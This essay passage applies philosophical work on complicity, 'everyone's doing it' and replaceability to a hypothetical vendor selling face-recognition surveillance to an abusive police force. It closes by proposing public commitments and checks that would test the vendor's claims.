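Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. In their view, someone who contributes to another person's wrong is more to blame if the wrong is worse, if the contributor acts more freely and knowingly or shares the wrongdoer's purpose, and if the act contributes more. An act can count as a contribution even if the wrong would have happened without it, provided the act could have turned out to be needed.

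The vendor in the police example scores badly on several of these. Jailing critics is a serious wrong, the vendor knows about it, and nobody is forcing it to sell. Its limits help mainly by showing that it doesn't share the force's purpose. They also reduce its contribution, but only when they actually prevent a prohibited use. If the contract forbids searches for protesters and the police run them anyway, the vendor has contributed to those arrests as much as a vendor with no such clause.

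A vendor's responsibility also depends on how it delivers the product. A company that hosts a system and updates it every month is more deeply involved than one that sells a copy of its software and does nothing further, because it keeps contributing, but it can also stop. It is therefore much more to blame if it learns of abuse and carries on. Until August 2025, Microsoft could plead ignorance of what Unit 8200 was storing, but it would have had a much weaker excuse if it had changed nothing afterwards.

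Lepora and Goodin think someone can be complicit and still be doing the best thing available, so complicity isn't always a reason to leave. One of their cases is the aid agencies that fed refugees in camps controlled by perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide. Staying helped the killers, but leaving would have abandoned people who needed food. A vendor could accept this about its police contract, but it would then have to stop describing its limits as proof that it isn't complicit.

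### When everyone else is doing it

Businesses often say that everyone's doing it, which is different from saying that someone worse would do it. *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (Green, 1991) sets out five conditions for accepting the excuse. They concern what the company would unavoidably lose by holding back, the direct harm the practice does to others, whether joining in would encourage more of it, whether holding back would discourage it, and whether holding back would unavoidably lead to something worse.

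The police contract meets the last condition, because the example assumes that a worse vendor would step in, but it does badly on direct harm. Holding back would hurt some vendors more than others. Microsoft could give up police sales with little effect on its business, while a start-up that sells only to police might have to close, which Green counts as a real hardship.

The two conditions about encouragement matter most here. Green asks what would happen if everyone knew the rule a company was following, even if nobody actually finds out. Here the rule would be that a vendor may sell to an abusive police force if it expects a worse vendor to do so otherwise. Any vendor with a low opinion of its rivals could then sell, and the force could persuade each bidder to sell by mentioning the other. Green similarly argues, in Jim's case, that anyone who gives in to such an offer invites others to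 use people as agents of violence in the same way.

Richard De George was more skeptical of the excuse. His reply, *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), begins by observing that children try it on their parents without success. Parents are right to reject it, because one child's bad behaviour doesn't take the place of another's. The vendor has a better case than the child only if its sale keeps the rival out of the market.

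### Replaceability and the people who get hurt

The philosopher William MacAskill applies similar reasoning to jobs in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013). He asks whether someone who wants to do good may take a lucrative job in a harmful industry and give much of the pay to charity. In his example, Sophie could become an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she declines, someone else will do the work. As long as she causes no more carbon emissions than that person would, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill says that even those worst hit by climate change would ask her to take it if they understood the facts.

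This works for carbon because it warms the planet the same way no matter who emits it. Face matching harms particular people, and two systems will make different mistakes. Suppose 35 of the 60 people arrested with the careful vendor's system would also have been arrested with the rival's. Selling then spares 65 people but leads to the arrest of 25 who would otherwise have been left alone, and who would certainly not have asked the vendor to sell.

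MacAskill thinks that even this can be acceptable. He compares it to diverting a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one. The harm has to be an unintended side effect, and the good has to outweigh it. False matches might count as a side effect, since the vendor doesn't want them and tries to prevent them. But arresting correctly identified protesters is what the police force bought the system for. A more accurate product makes fewer false matches but also finds more of the government's critics, so the vendor that looks more careful on an accuracy test could do more harm.

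MacAskill also excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man or a concentration camp guard, no matter who would otherwise do the job. One of his several reasons is that a morally sensitive person could hardly bring themselves to do such work. He classes the arms industry as merely controversial. Selling surveillance tools to a force that jails critics could count as either, depending on how bad the force is.

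Todd (2012) points out in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing a person with their replacement is complicated, because whoever misses out on the job takes another one and displaces somebody there, and so on down a chain. If the careful vendor wins the police contract, its rival's sales staff are free to approach the next abusive force on their list. If they make a sale there that leads to 50 extra wrongful arrests, those outweigh the 40 that the careful vendor prevented. Software companies can serve many customers at once, so the rival might have sold to both forces anyway, but a vendor that counts only the contract it won will tend to overstate the good it did.

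The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill and Todd helped to found, published *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* in 2015. It advised readers to be wary of anyone who used replaceability to argue that they would have little impact, and said such claims needed much more detailed analysis than people usually gave them.

### The judge who profits

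The vendor itself judges whether its rivals are worse, and it gets paid if it decides they are. This can distort even an honest judgment. Its managers know their own safeguards in detail and their rivals' mainly by reputation, so two companies can each sincerely believe that the other is the careless one.

The more vendors there are, the more likely it is that one will sell through an honest mistake. Suppose five vendors are considering the police contract, and none of them should sell. If each independently has a one in five chance of wrongly concluding that its sale would be for the best, the chance that at least one sells is about two in three. The others can then cite that sale as proof that somebody always steps in.

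People also tend to assign credit and blame in their own favour. A post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, makes this point about people who take high-paying jobs so they can give money away. They can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less burdened by the harm, because responsibility for it is shared. The vendor could similarly take full credit for the 40 arrests it prevented and blame the police for the other 60.

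According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), notes for an ethics course, Glover worried that people who came to accept the "no difference" excuse would use it to rationalise terrible behaviour. He discusses keeping the doctrine to a few people who could be trusted to apply it well. That would be a very bad arrangement for companies, because the people trusted with the doctrine would be the ones making the sales.

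The excuse could still be true in a given case. Green calls his fifth condition the "Judenrat condition", after the councils of Jewish leaders in German-occupied areas during the Holocaust. Members often argued that they had to cooperate because the Germans would otherwise take direct control and treat people even worse. Green considers this argument logically valid but says its factual premise usually turned out to be false. Those leaders were acting under threat of death and for the sake of their own communities. A vendor with a sales target and no such threat has less reason to trust its own forecast of what would happen if it refused.

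### Checks a company could accept beforehand

A vendor that wants others to believe its forecast can write it down before signing, specifically enough that it could turn out to be wrong. For the police contract, it might write the following.

| Commitment | In the police example | What would count against the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Name the expected replacement | A particular rival, able to deliver within six months | The rival never bid, or similar forces that lost a vendor went without |
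| State the safeguard gap | 60 wrongful arrests a year instead of 100 | Forces that use the rival's system do no worse |
| Set a use to refuse whoever else sells | Identifying people at protests | It allows the use after a rival offers it |
| Report the outcome | Searches, arrests and complaints, published every year | It publishes nothing, or finds abuse and stays |

Once the vendor sells, nobody can observe what the rival would have done with the same customer, so the best evidence will come from contracts the vendor refused or lost. If it turned down ten police forces and only four had a similar system a year later, its belief that somebody always steps in is wrong, and it should say so before using the argument again. If naming a competitor in public would invite a lawsuit, the vendor could give its forecast of what that competitor would do to an outside auditor, who would publish it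 later.

A vendor shouldn't decide whether to refuse a use by calculating the consequences at the time of the sale. If it will reconsider whenever a rival offers protest surveillance, the police can reopen the question by finding such a rival or claiming to have found one. A fixed refusal will sometimes lead to a worse outcome than selling would, but it gives the police nothing to bargain with, and outsiders can easily tell whether the vendor has kept to it.

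When Anthropic relies on this kind of argument, its Risk Reports must include a comparison with competitors, but Anthropic makes that comparison itself. An outside reviewer with access to both companies' records would be a stronger check, though competitors may not share their records.

MacAskill suggests that people who fear a lucrative job will corrupt them should announce in advance how much they plan to give away, or sign a legal deed that binds them to do it. A vendor could likewise bind itself to give away its profit from the police contract. If it still wanted to sell, its claim to be protecting people would be much easier to believe, although it would keep some self-interest in the sale because it would gain experience and a customer to show to other buyers. Few companies are likely to volunteer for this, and an abusive police force may well refuse to let a supplier publish arrest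 figures. Without those figures, the vendor could not show that its limits work and should not use them to justify the sale.

### Refusing at other people's expense

A company can also misuse a refusal. Glover names the Solzhenitsyn principle after the novelist's remark that a brave man may have to let lies come into the world, but not through him. In the police example, a vendor that follows this principle avoids contributing to the 60 arrests, but 40 more people go to jail. The vendor may also profit from refusing, since customers and staff like a company with principles. The owners who sold their polluting plants got better environmental ratings while the pollution continued.

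Williams considered the charge that a refusal like Jim's would be "self-indulgent squeamishness". He replied that the charge begs the question, because it treats Jim's revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling, when to Jim it is a sign that the act is wrong. That is a fair answer for a person, but Williams also observes that the captives, "quite properly, have no interest in Jim's" integrity, and the people the police will arrest have no interest in the vendor's. If a company refuses on principle, knowing that others will be harmed as a result, it owes them some account of why the principle justifies that harm. Glover's side effects could supply one, provided the company does the campaigning that its refusal leaves it free to do.

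MacAskill asks what the people at risk would ask for. The vendor could ask them before it decides, by consulting defence lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who deal with the police force. Some may want the supplier that keeps logs and answers complaints. Others may say that a respected company's name would help the force more than the company's limits would restrain it, and ask the vendor to help them stop the force from buying from any supplier.
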